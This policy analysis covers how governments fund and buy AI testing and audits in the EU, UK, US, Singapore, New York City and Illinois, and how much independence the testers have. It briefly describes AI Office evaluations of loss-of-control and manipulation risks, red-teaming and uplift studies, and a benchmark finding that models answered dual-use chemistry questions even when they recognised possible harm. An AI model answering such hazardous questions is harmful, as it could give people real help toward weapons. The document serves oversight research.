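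A shortage of fees also changes how a tester behaves. Suppose a health node needs €2 million a year, or €10 million over five years. Its grant has ended, and it charges €20,000 per review, so it must sell 100 reviews a year. By the end of 2024, all four networks together had supported 311 users, many of them perhaps for free. The node would welcome five large vendors that each ordered ten reviews a year, and those five would supply half its income.

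One vendor brings in an X-ray model, and the node's engineers find that it misses cancers on scans from portable machines. The vendor asks them to call this "an opportunity for further optimisation". If they refuse, the vendor can take all ten reviews to a node in another country, which sets its own prices and has the same badge. The first node would then lose €200,000 a year, enough to pay two or three engineers. The vendor doesn't need to threaten this, because the manager and the engineer writing the report can both work out what the node would lose.

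The grant makes this pressure much weaker. A small company that pays nothing cannot punish a node by withholding a fee, although it can still leave and reduce the number of users. This is the strongest argument for the current funding, but it applies only until the grant ends.

A reputation for rigour gives the node some protection, but hospitals rarely see its reports, so they can hardly tell a strict node from a lenient one. If hospitals trusted the reports and refused to buy a product without one, vendors would have a reason to accept unfavourable findings.

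If member states step in with funding, as the Commission's report recommended for the materials test beds, the node comes to depend on a ministry. A fixed annual sum, regardless of the number of clients, would let the node lose a vendor's business without having to cut engineers. A subsidy per client would still tie the node's income to keeping its vendors. The ministry may also have wanted the node as a way to attract talent to the region, which the Commission advertised to governments as a benefit of joining.

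The Digital Europe Programme runs only to 2027. For the EU's next long-term budget, the Commission has proposed a European Competitiveness Fund with a section for digital projects. The fund could in principle support the facilities, but judging by its name, its purpose would be to make Europe more competitive.

### A facility for generative AI

The four networks were designed before generative AI had become a commercial product for most companies, and the EU is now adding it to them. The European Commission's *Digital Europe Work Programme 2025-2027* (2026) allocates €87.3 million in total to this work and several other activities, including AI for medical imaging and test beds for virtual worlds.

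The EU plans to add a facility for generative AI. Tiko Pro's *Testing GenAI4EU applications at scale and under real-world conditions*, a grant consultancy's summary of the call, puts the indicative budget at €10 million, a quarter or less of what each existing network has. The facility would need sites in at least three countries and would run for 24 to 36 months, with the EU paying half and member states up to half. Applications are due in the second quarter of 2027, so the facility is unlikely to open before late that year.

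The facility would test applications, such as a chatbot for nurses, that have already passed laboratory tests. Its clients would have to be headquartered in eligible countries, which rules out the American developers of the leading models. A European company that builds its chatbot on one of those models could still have the chatbot tested, but the facility might learn little about the underlying model.

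Under the plan, the facility must ensure that the products it validates comply with the AI Act where the law applies, so its verdict would carry more weight than a friendly review. The plan also calls for the consortium to represent AI developers, alongside infrastructure providers, users and compliance experts. Developers know how their systems fail, and their advice would improve the tests. But if they are full members, they could help set the methods and prices of a facility that judges their own products or those of their rivals. The organisers could avoid most of this conflict of interest by giving developers an advisory role and keeping them away from individual results.

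### Testing for regulators

The AI Act also provides for a very different kind of public tester. Under *Article 84* of the Act, the European Commission must designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures" to support market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on sale and can order a company to withdraw or recall them. The structures must also give independent technical or scientific advice at the request of these authorities, the Commission or the Act's board of member states' representatives.

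In February 2024 the Commission opened a call for a pilot project to prepare for this, with a budget of €1.5 million. The winner was to develop procedures for testing whether AI systems comply with the Act, try them on some systems, train the authorities' staff and recommend how to set up permanent structures. The parties were due to sign the grant in February 2025.

These structures may work only for market surveillance authorities, the Commission and other public bodies, so developers cannot hire them. Suppose a hospital complains about the X-ray model, the national authority asks the testing structure to examine it, and the structure finds that the model misses cancers on scans from portable machines. The vendor did not choose the tester and has no fee to withhold. The finding goes to an authority that can take the product off the market, so in this case the test can work as a filter,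 though only after the product is on sale.

The four facilities for developers have about 150 times the budget of the pilot. Some of that gap is reasonable, since the pilot mostly has to write and try out procedures, while the facilities run tractors and hospital robots for years. But the Commission made a similar choice within the same call, which didn't involve such equipment. It offered €6 million for tools and guidance to help companies and public bodies comply with the Act, and €2 million to support regulatory sandboxes. Testing for the regulators got 16% of the call's total.

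The EU pays the whole cost of the pilot, so the winner does not need fees or a national sponsor. This protects it from client capture but means it relies heavily on one funder. The Commission chooses the structures, can ask them for advice and promotes European AI. For example, the Digital Europe Programme supports OpenEuroLLM, a project to build an open-source European language model. If an authority requested a test of a product built on that model, a bad result would embarrass the institution that pays the tester.

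The Commission will also have to decide which laboratories can do this work. It told applicants to build on existing initiatives, including the test facilities, which is sensible because Europe has few laboratories with the right skills. But a laboratory that has helped a vendor repair its evaluation plan should not later tell a regulator whether the product is safe. A simple rule would bar each laboratory from testing for a regulator any product on which it has advised the developer. To enforce that rule, the authorities would need to know who the facilities' clients were, and at present very few of those clients are publicly known.

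## Governments as testers and as buyers of tests

To find out what an AI model can do, a government may employ its own testers, buy tests from outside, or do both. Its own testers can hold security clearances, work with secret material and apply what they learn from one model to the next, but they are difficult to hire. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser at the European Parliament, told a conference that most EU member states were "almost broke" and were losing technical experts to better-paying technology companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. An outside evaluator already has the experts, and a state contract may help it grow, but the state then has to trust a supplier that may also sell services to AI developers.

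Buying a test gives the state more control than a grant does. Applicants for grants from Britain's Fairness Innovation Challenge proposed their own projects, but DSIT (2025) set out in detail what it wanted from SpecOps, a Seattle company, in a £999,600 contract for the UK AI Security Institute. SpecOps had to build simulated company networks in which an AI agent could attempt a complete cyberattack. The networks had to run on the institute's own testing software and come with an automated grader, an estimate of the expertise a human would need, and a worked solution to every task. DSIT also told SpecOps not to try the tasks on any model that keeps logs, presumably to keep the tasks out of developers' training data.

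The government chose the question, received the answers and limited what the supplier could do with its own work. A team with a research grant can usually publish an awkward result without asking permission. A contractor's freedom to publish depends on its contract, which the buyer normally drafts.

### Who inspects in nine other industries

Stein and colleagues compared nine existing auditing regimes, eight American and one European, to work out when the state should do its own testing. The regimes cover civil aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. For each regime, they estimated how severe and uncertain the risks are, how hard it is to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the evidence is. They then compared these estimates with the share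 of the auditing that public bodies do themselves.

Public bodies do more where the scores are high and a few companies dominate the market. In nuclear cybersecurity, government inspectors and the operator's staff both collect evidence, and the government judges it. Private firms do most of the checking of radio devices, because there are too many for an agency to test each one and a faulty one does limited harm. Private firms also do most of the checking of company accounts.

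Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into a procedure. A government should first ask how critical the audit is. If the risks are severe or poorly understood, or the evidence is sensitive, a public body or an auditor it appoints should do the work. The government should then ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. A large volume of routine checks favours private firms. For developers of frontier models, this leads to roughly the following division:

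| What needs checking | Who should check it |
|---|---|
| How the company manages risk | Private auditors under public oversight |
| How well it protects its models from theft | Private auditors under public oversight, unless the information is too sensitive |
| How a model scores on standard tests, without a view of its inner workings | Private auditors under public oversight |
| Whether a model poses critical dangers, where testers need deeper access or secret information | Public bodies or experts they appoint |

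The arrangement in the last row is expensive because it requires many staff. A test for a single threat could take up to a dozen people, and Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for auditing. Many would have to be technical specialists, who make up more than 70% of the auditing teams at the US Food and Drug Administration.

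The study describes who audits in each industry but, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge, does not measure whether the audits work. A regime that had failed for years would count as much as a good one. Some of the measures are also crude. For example, the researchers judged public concern about an industry by counting Google News results. Still, it is informative that governments do so much of the inspection themselves in industries where an accident could be catastrophic.

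The argument for rating public bodies as highly independent relies on public scrutiny of them. That is its weakest part when applied to AI, because the dangers that justify government testing are also the ones governments are most likely to test for in secret. The public may therefore have little to scrutinise.

### The AI Office's €9.08 million tender

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. It has chosen to appoint outside experts to help with the most dangerous subjects. In its tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, the Commission asked for help in monitoring compliance and assessing systemic risks, which are harms large enough to affect the EU market or society as a whole. The work came in six lots, for which organisations could bid separately. SamuelK (2025), in *Your AI Safety org could get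 EU funding up to €9.08M*, explained that bidders needed at least one significant reference project, and that organisations from ineligible countries could take part only as subcontractors. The lots had these values:

| Lot | Value | Per year over three years | Known winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | €600,000 | FAR.AI, with SecureBio and SaferAI |
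| Cyberattacks | €2 million | €667,000 | Unclear |
| Loss of control over AI | €1.8 million | €600,000 | Unclear |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | €400,000 | Leader unclear, FAR.AI is a subcontractor |
| Social risks such as discrimination | €1.2 million | €400,000 | Technopolis Group and partners |
| Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | €360,000 | Unclear |

The total is €9.08 million, but a copy of the formal notice on the Romanian tender site licitatia.ro, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), gives an estimated value of €9.33 million.

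For each of the five risks, the contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to agree on scenarios and thresholds for concern. Suppose they choose a scenario in which a chemistry student tries to make a nerve agent. They would identify the stages at which the student would normally fail and decide how much help from a model would be alarming. They would then match existing public tests to those stages and write new ones where there are gaps. The AI Office would get a standard procedure for using the tests and a template for the report.

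The AI Office can also order more demanding work, including red-teaming and uplift studies. An uplift study tests how much better people do a task with a model than without one. The contractors regularly brief the office on new models and incidents.

FAR.AI, an American research non-profit, named its partners in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). SecureBio assesses biological threats and SaferAI models risk, while GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp are subcontractors. The work lasts three years. SecureBio (2026) called this its second major government contract for such evaluations, after one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It will contribute its existing test of virology skills and measure how well human experts do on the same kinds of question, so that the AI Office can compare a model's scores with theirs.

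SamuelK, who worked for a company that helps bidders, had complained that EU tenders for AI usually go to "the same standard consultants", who know the paperwork but not the subject. Specialists won the work on chemical and biological weapons. A consultancy won the contract for social risks, but it has technical partners such as Algorithm Audit and the Dutch research organisation TNO. That contract runs until the end of 2028, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026).

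Technopolis helped the Commission's AI Office prepare the code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. It also carried out the outside study behind the Commission's evaluation of the Digital Europe Programme. That programme pays for this tender, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025), so the consultancy has assessed a programme that funds it. There is no sign that this affected its findings, and large consultancies often hold several contracts with one institution. But Technopolis could lose more than the value of this contract by annoying the Commission.

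### What half a million euros a year pays for

If all six contracts run for three years, the average is about €504,000 per lot per year, which isn't much for this kind of work. A dozen people on $122,000 a year, the salary Stein and colleagues give for a nuclear cybersecurity analyst, would cost about $1.5 million in pay alone, more than twice the average. The contractors won't need a dozen people all year, but they also have to pay for workshops, new tests and briefings.

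British prices also suggest that the EU's budgets are small. SpecOps's seven-week contract was worth £999,600, more than the EU's cyberattack lot will receive in a year. DSIT (2025) agreed to pay Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, £5 million for 40 to 60 studies, or around £100,000 each. At that price, three uplift studies a year would use up more than half the EU's money for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which six organisations already have to share.

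The small sums have a mixed effect on independence. An organisation that receives perhaps €100,000 a year from the Commission can afford to lose the contract, so funder capture is unlikely. But it needs other income, and AI developers are obvious customers. If it earns €400,000 a year from one developer and the AI Office asks it to red-team that developer's new model, a harsh report could cost it four times what the Commission pays it.

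The three winners did not list their other clients in their announcements, so readers cannot tell which of them also work for AI companies. EU procurement rules let the Commission reject a bidder whose other interests could harm its work. If the Commission applied these rules strictly, it might lose many of the most experienced evaluators. It would be more practical to publish each contractor's income from AI developers and bar the contractor from working on any model whose developer had paid it in the previous two years.

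### Tests that only the Commission can see

The new tests will be "private to the Commission". Keeping them private makes sense because published questions can enter the training data of later models, which then score well without being safer. Scale AI, an American testing company, did not circulate the data for its own government benchmark because models adapt to widely distributed tests.

Keeping a test secret makes its mistakes harder to find. If the marking scheme has the wrong answer to a question about nerve agents, no outside chemist will point it out. The developer of a model that fails can reasonably ask how it was tested, while the public has to take a favourable result on trust. Assurance firms might also find the test useful but never see it, so the public money spent on it would help the market less than it could.

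Britain has been more open with Inspect, the testing software that the UK AI Security Institute develops with Meridian Labs. The institute says Inspect now offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations. The SpecOps contract combined this public software with confidential tasks. The AI Office could likewise publish its methods, its software and a few sample questions while keeping the other questions secret. It could also have a second laboratory check the secret questions before using them against a developer.

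### External evaluators and a planned European body

The voluntary Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which shows developers how to comply with the AI Act, creates some private demand for evaluators. Developers whose models pose systemic risks should test the models themselves and also bring in adequately qualified independent evaluators. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that these developers must send the AI Office any available reports from the evaluators along with their own report on the model.

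The developer still hires the evaluator but cannot keep a finished report from the regulator, which is an improvement on an ordinary private audit. A developer could choose a lenient evaluator, so the definitions of "independent" and "adequately qualified" are crucial.

The Commission has promised to propose criteria. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop on them, planned for 15 July. It wanted people who had evaluated such models or written influential work on the subject. These qualifications are sensible, but established evaluators have an interest in rules that newcomers would find hard to meet. The workshop was not meant to cover the rules for independent experts whom the Commission itself may appoint to test a model. As of July, the Commission had not yet proposed the criteria.

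That month the Commission also announced plans for an EU "evaluation capacity" by 2027. It would test AI models, including their ability to carry out cyberattacks, and warn of new dangers. The Commission is concerned that most leading evaluators are outside the EU. Its own tender illustrates the problem, since FAR.AI and SecureBio are both American. The Commission said it would launch a call to set up the new body, but did not give a budget or say whether developers would pay for its work.

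The new body would support the AI Office and offer developers a European option for the external evaluations in the code. It would help developers comply, but it would not be a conformity assessment body, so it could not certify that a model complies with the law.

These roles can conflict. Suppose a developer asks the body in March to test the safeguards on a new model, and the body finds them adequate. In October, criminals use the model to break into a hospital's computers. The AI Office opens an investigation and asks the same body whether the safeguards were good enough. If the body says no, it also has to explain why it found them adequate in March.

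The Commission could fairly answer that Europe has too few experts for two separate bodies, and that both roles need the same tests. The AI Office will see the reports in any case, and the new body cannot give a developer formal approval because it has no power to certify. But a developer under investigation would surely cite a favourable report from a body the EU had set up, whatever its legal status.

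One body could serve both the AI Office and developers if the AI Office commissioned and paid for every test and sent the developer a copy of the results. The developer would get the information it needs but would have no fee to withhold. If developers are clients, the body should stay out of investigations of any model it has tested for them, like the test facilities. The EU would then need another evaluator for those investigations, and the contractors from the tender could do some of the work.

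Making the AI Office the only customer would increase the risk of funder capture. In the same plan, the Commission described its support for a European open-source frontier model, which gets time on public supercomputers. The new body may one day have to tell the Commission that a model the Commission helped to create is unsafe. That would be easier if the body could publish its findings without the Commission's approval.

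Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request access to a model for evaluation, require changes, restrict or withdraw the model, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Its contractors could therefore test a model that the developer would rather not show them.

### The UK institute as a customer

The UK AI Security Institute depends on developers' willingness to share their models. *Looking ahead Synergies between the EU AI Office UK AISI* (2025) contrasts the institute, which handles companies' proprietary information, with the AI Office, which is a regulator. A company may speak more openly to a tester that cannot fine it. But the institute has to consider whether a critical publication will make the next developer less willing to cooperate.

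The institute also buys a lot of outside work. Besides the SpecOps and Prolific contracts, DSIT paid Smarter Society £2.3 million to administer a fund for external evaluations from October 2024 to March 2025 (DSIT, 2025). The institute wanted to "massively increase" the number of tests it could run for dangerous abilities. In July 2025, Rethink Priorities UK received a contract of up to £5 million for research and evaluations (DSIT, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, 2025). DSIT also bought methods for monitoring the risks of AI in critical infrastructure under a £348,959 contract (DSIT, 2026).

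Together with a review described below, these contracts are worth up to £13.7 million, more than the whole £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, and the institute's purchases reached outside organisations sooner. Excluding Prolific, which supplies research participants and is not an assurer, the total is still £8.7 million. DSIT wrote in *AI Strategic Business Partner* that the institute wanted to stimulate "the wider safety research marketplace", partly by hiring firms to help develop evaluations.

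Bids for the Rethink Priorities contract were scored 70% on quality, 20% on price and 10% on social value. The contract attracted 18 bids, 13 of them from small and medium-sized organisations, so many organisations wanted to test frontier models for the government, though some of the losing bids may have been weak. The NPL contract covered different tasks, but the 18 bids further weaken DSIT's case for awarding it without a competition six months later.

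These contracts mostly pay for tests and research that the institute uses itself. The supplier works for the institute rather than for an AI developer, which helps protect it from client capture. But a firm that spends two years writing secret tests for one institute may have little to show other customers. If the institute changes its priorities, the firm is left with skilled staff but no product to sell. Suppliers would depend less on the institute if they were allowed to publish their methods and reuse tests it has retired.

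DSIT also paid SaferAI £63,542.92 to review how the institute assesses risk (DSIT, 2025). This is encouraging, because few testers invite outsiders to check their methods. However, DSIT chose SaferAI without a competition, and a reviewer that hopes for more work has a reason to soften its criticism. Publishing the full review would let others judge how frank it was.

This spending is harder to follow than it should be. DSIT published its contract with Smarter Society almost a year after awarding it, and its contract with SpecOps eight weeks after the work was due to end. The notice for the SaferAI review is titled "Justification", and the one for Prolific is titled "5000000", probably because someone entered the price in the title field. A small firm looking for its first government contract might easily miss both notices.

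### The US centre

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is much smaller than the UK institute. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The UK institute's contract with Rethink Priorities alone could cost more than half of that.

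In June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill to give the centre a basis in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. The $20 million would be only a ceiling, since Congress has to provide the money separately each year.

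A centre with so little money has reason to look for partners that cover their own costs. In February 2025 it signed a joint research agreement with Scale AI. Under US law, a federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment to this kind of agreement but cannot pay its partner. The first result was DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve either harmless or harmful purposes. Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that the government chose chemistry and Scale provided expertise in building tests.

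Scale ran the questions on about 30 frontier models. They answered about half correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. More worryingly, models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a dangerous use. Scale had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

This work is useful and costs the taxpayer little, but Scale hopes for something in return. Fenkell told FedScoop that the company could build such tests "over and over again" to give the whole government a testing capacity. Scale also serves private clients, and Meta, which develops AI models, bought almost half of the company in 2025. The government chooses the subject of the tests, which helps prevent a partner from steering attention away from its customers' weaknesses. This safeguard would be stronger if the centre also checked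 the questions and itself ran the tests on Meta's models.

In March 2026 the centre began helping the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to test AI systems before staff use them. GSA said the goal was to help agencies adopt AI faster and more securely. Testing for a buyer carries less risk of client capture than testing for a vendor, although a buyer in a hurry may also prefer favourable results.

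By November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Scale had published its DualChem findings less than two weeks earlier. The public could therefore read a private company's account of the joint work but not the centre's new research.

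## Subsidised and legally required demand

A government can bring customers to assurance firms instead of paying the firms directly. In a matched pilot, an agency introduces companies that use AI to firms that can test it. With a subsidised certificate, the state pays part of the cost of having a company's product assessed. Under a purchasing rule, public bodies must buy only AI that an outsider has checked, or at least prefer it. A legal duty requires companies to get the check whether or not they want to sell to public bodies.

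For the vendor of the chest X-ray model, the usual terms would look like this:

| Method | Who chooses the assurer | Who pays | How the vendor can avoid the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pilot | Vendor, from firms the agency introduces | Vendor, unless the tester works for free | By not joining |
| Subsidised certificate | Vendor, often from an approved list | State and vendor | By not applying |
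| Purchasing rule | Usually the vendor | Usually the vendor | By selling only to private hospitals |
| Legal duty | Usually the vendor | Vendor | By leaving the market or breaking the law |

A government could change any of these terms. For example, it could require assurance by law and choose each company's assurer. The laws in New York City and Illinois leave that choice to the companies.

### Singapore's matched tests

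Singapore launched its Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The organisers were the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a state regulator, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. One aim was to grow the local and international markets for third-party assurance, according to *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, a statement from the country's digital ministry (MDDI).

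The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* sets out the rules for taking part. The application had to use generative AI and be deployed or close to deployment. The tester had to come from outside the organisations that built or deployed it, and had to test the application itself, not just review the company's procedures. By May 2025 the organisers had paired 17 companies with 16 testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places.

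The published findings are mostly about how to test. Testers found it hard to decide what to test. They rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check applications for offensive or harmful content, because a general chatbot benchmark reveals little about a bank's chatbot. They usually had to write their own test data. They relied mainly on people and other language models to mark the answers, and the AI Verify Foundation warned that the models' marking needs careful checking against human judgement.

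This knowledge is useful, and a firm that had paid the full cost of acquiring it might well have kept it secret. But a buyer can't learn from it which of the 17 applications worked.

The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. A company applies, meets several testers and picks one after what the AI Verify Foundation calls "commercial discussions". The two then have three months to finish the test and write a case study for publication. The case study covers the method and the practical difficulties but not the results, which stay with the company and the tester (AI Verify Foundation, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, 2025). IMDA sees the results only if the company or the tester asks to share them.

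In one of the later tests, the testing firm Guardrails AI examined a chatbot that junior doctors at Changi General Hospital use to look up treatment protocols and drug doses. Under these terms, another hospital could learn how Guardrails AI tested the doses, but not how many the chatbot got wrong.

The state contributed little money. IMDA and the foundation did not charge for guidance or introductions, and some testers appear to have worked for free in the hope of paid work later. In 2025 the foundation was "working towards" paying part of the testers' fees. The money would go through the companies being tested, partly on condition that the testing took place in Singapore. There is no published sign that the foundation has paid any. A large firm like PwC can bear the expense of free testing far more easily than a start-up with ten staff.

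By May 2026 the programme had supported tests of 30 applications, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The latest group accounted for 13, so the rest are probably the original 17. Thirteen tests in a year would not support an industry. However, the foundation accepts only applications that add to its knowledge, so it was not aiming for a large number of tests. Some companies may also have gone on to buy tests privately.

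Participants in the pilot also complained about cost. Nicolas Miailhe of the testing firm PRISM Eval said in the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* that arranging tests was too expensive and complicated, particularly for organisations without large security budgets or much expertise in language models. Others wanted a scheme to accredit testers, and common standards so that two testers would reach the same result on the same system.

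### Accreditation without a fee

Singapore announced such a scheme in May 2026. On 14 October IMDA named the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). Four of them had carried out nine of the 13 most recent sandbox tests, so the sandbox seems to have helped firms build the track record that accreditation requires.

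The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* charges no fees, and accreditation lasts 12 months. The foundation checks a firm's technical skill, track record, finances and capacity, and whether it can do what it advertises. It also expects firms to commit to doing business in Singapore. Accredited firms may get introductions to customers.

The published criteria do not include impartiality, although one sandbox tester, Fion Lee-Madan of Asenion, said that accreditation would let firms prove their independence. The foundation may consider impartiality as part of a firm's "good standing", but a buyer cannot tell from the list. The check on finances may help a little, since a firm with cash reserves can afford to lose a client, but it may also shut out new firms.

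One advantage of free accreditation is that it lowers a small firm's costs without paying for any particular finding. But the foundation also runs the sandbox, introduces testers to customers and decides every year whether to renew their accreditation. Its parent wants companies to adopt AI. Funder capture is therefore possible even if a tester has never received a grant.

### Certificates and purchasing preferences

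South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, combines a subsidy with a purchasing preference. Article 30 lets the government help smaller companies pay to have their AI verified or certified. Under the same article, companies should try to have "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in healthcare or hiring, verified or certified before they offer it, and public bodies must give priority to certified products.

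It makes sense to combine a certification subsidy with a preference for certified products in public purchasing. If a certificate costs an X-ray vendor $50,000 and the state pays half, the vendor still needs a reason to spend the other $25,000, and the chance of selling to public hospitals provides one. But a preference is a weak reason if hospitals can choose a cheaper uncertified model.

Europe has older voluntary schemes. Malta set up an authority in 2018 to certify blockchain systems and later extended the certification to AI. The applicant hires an auditor from the authority's register. In Denmark, business associations and a consumer group launched the D-seal in 2021. It is a label for companies that handle data responsibly and includes criteria for AI.

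A voluntary certificate can reward careful companies, but it does little about careless ones, which won't apply for one unless customers start asking why they don't have it. Legislators who want to reach careless companies have to make the check compulsory.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, requires employers to have hiring software audited for bias. It covers tools that score or rank candidates for jobs and promotions. *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), a presentation from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), explains that an employer must complete the audit within the year before using such a tool, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates about the tool.

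The regulations that accompany the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) set out the simple calculation at the core of the audit. The auditor works out how often the tool selects people from each sex and racial group, then divides each rate by the highest rate. If a tool passes 200 of 1,000 men and 140 of 1,000 women, the rates are 20% and 14%, and the women's "impact ratio" is 0.70. Many American employers treat a ratio under 0.80 as a warning sign of discrimination.

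Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and the employer may keep using the tool after a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The employer or the tool's vendor chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool and must have no financial interest in either company.

The regulations largely leave it to the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. An auditor can satisfy the law with a day's work on a spreadsheet, so few employers would pay for a month spent investigating why the tool rejects women.

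The law created less work than auditors might have hoped. Groves and colleagues counted nineteen published audits in the law's first six months, as cited in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). At least 116 were public by early November 2024, still a small number for a city with more than four million jobs.

Nobody can turn these counts into a compliance rate, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. If a bank has published no audit, outsiders cannot tell whether it uses no hiring tool, has concluded that its tool plays too small a part in its decisions for the law to apply, or is breaking the law.

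An employer also has a practical reason to take the generous view. Publishing a ratio of 0.70 gives rejected candidates evidence for a lawsuit, while publishing nothing risks a fine. The fine is up to $500 for the first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. If the city collected the fines, a full year of violations could cost an employer about $546,000, far more than an audit.

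The city mostly did not enforce the law. DCWP told the city council that it had not received a significant number of complaints and was taking an "education-first approach". Complaints are a poor way to find violations of this law, because a candidate whom the software rejects may never learn that the employer used it. If the employer skips both the audit and the notice, the lack of notice helps to hide the lack of an audit.

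In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The reviewers examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one, according to the compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

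These were potential violations, and 32 companies are too few to estimate a citywide rate. Still, the reviewers found many more problems than the department did, so the lack of complaints and penalties was weak evidence that employers were complying. The department has promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. If it does, a few city inspectors could bring auditors more customers than a new grant would.

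### Illinois and the developers of frontier models

Illinois has applied a similar duty to a much smaller group of companies. Its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. The act is the first US law to require third-party audits for frontier models. DLA Piper (2026) calls it the only US AI law that requires third-party audits at all, but New York City's law also does.

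The audit applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, such a developer must hire a third party for the audit every year.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets these conditions:

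- The developer selects and pays the auditor.
- Neither may have a financial interest in the other.
- The payment may not depend on the results.
- The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.
- The auditor must get all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, although the developer can restrict note-taking and copying and insist that the auditor read them on its premises.

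The ban on payment by results stops the crudest kind of pressure, in which a developer offers an auditor $2 million for a clean report and $1 million for a critical one. But the developer can still pay $2 million for a critical report and hire a different auditor the following year. The act's rules for auditors don't require the developer to explain the change, and the state doesn't license or assign the auditors.

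The act also does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the term covers a firm that earns $5 million a year advising the developer on cybersecurity. But the auditor must list its staff's conflicts of interest in the report, which would let readers see some of these relationships.

The auditor checks compliance with the act's main section, which requires a developer to write a framework for handling catastrophic risks, publish it and follow it. A developer's framework might treat a model as dangerous only if it answers 90% of a set of questions about biological weapons. If the model answers 85% and the company releases it, the company has followed its own framework. The auditor may think the 90% limit absurdly high, but the recommendations it must make concern how to improve compliance.

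Auditors could also reach the harder question through the same section's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the company announced that its model could not help anyone make a weapon, an auditor could ask for the evidence. Developers choose their auditors, and the depth of the audits will probably depend on how those auditors interpret the ban.

The publication requirement is the strongest part of the Illinois rules. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must put a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer chooses the redactions, which may protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must normally describe and justify them. So a developer cannot withhold a critical report entirely, as the vendor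 of the X-ray model could, but it can black out paragraphs. Officials who request the report are also entitled only to a redacted version.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The reputational damage from refusing an audit would probably do more harm than the fine.

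In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify to perform the audits at first. Accountants and compliance consultants may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or sufficient independence. Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, was more optimistic. He pointed to a growing number of small specialist firms and to international accounting firms that could do the work (*Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*).

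Both could be right if the two kinds of firm work together. The act allows an auditor to contract the experts it needs, so an accounting firm could sign the report and hire a small evaluator for the technical part. The developer would be the accounting firm's client, and the evaluator would depend on the accounting firm for its next job.

A draft bill circulated by federal legislators, the "Great American AI Act", would have the federal government license and oversee "independent verification organizations". Developers would still hire these auditors, but an auditor that wrote a dishonest report could lose its licence and therefore all its clients. The Illinois act would let developers follow a federal law instead if the state found the federal audit and reporting requirements at least equivalent to its own.

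### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

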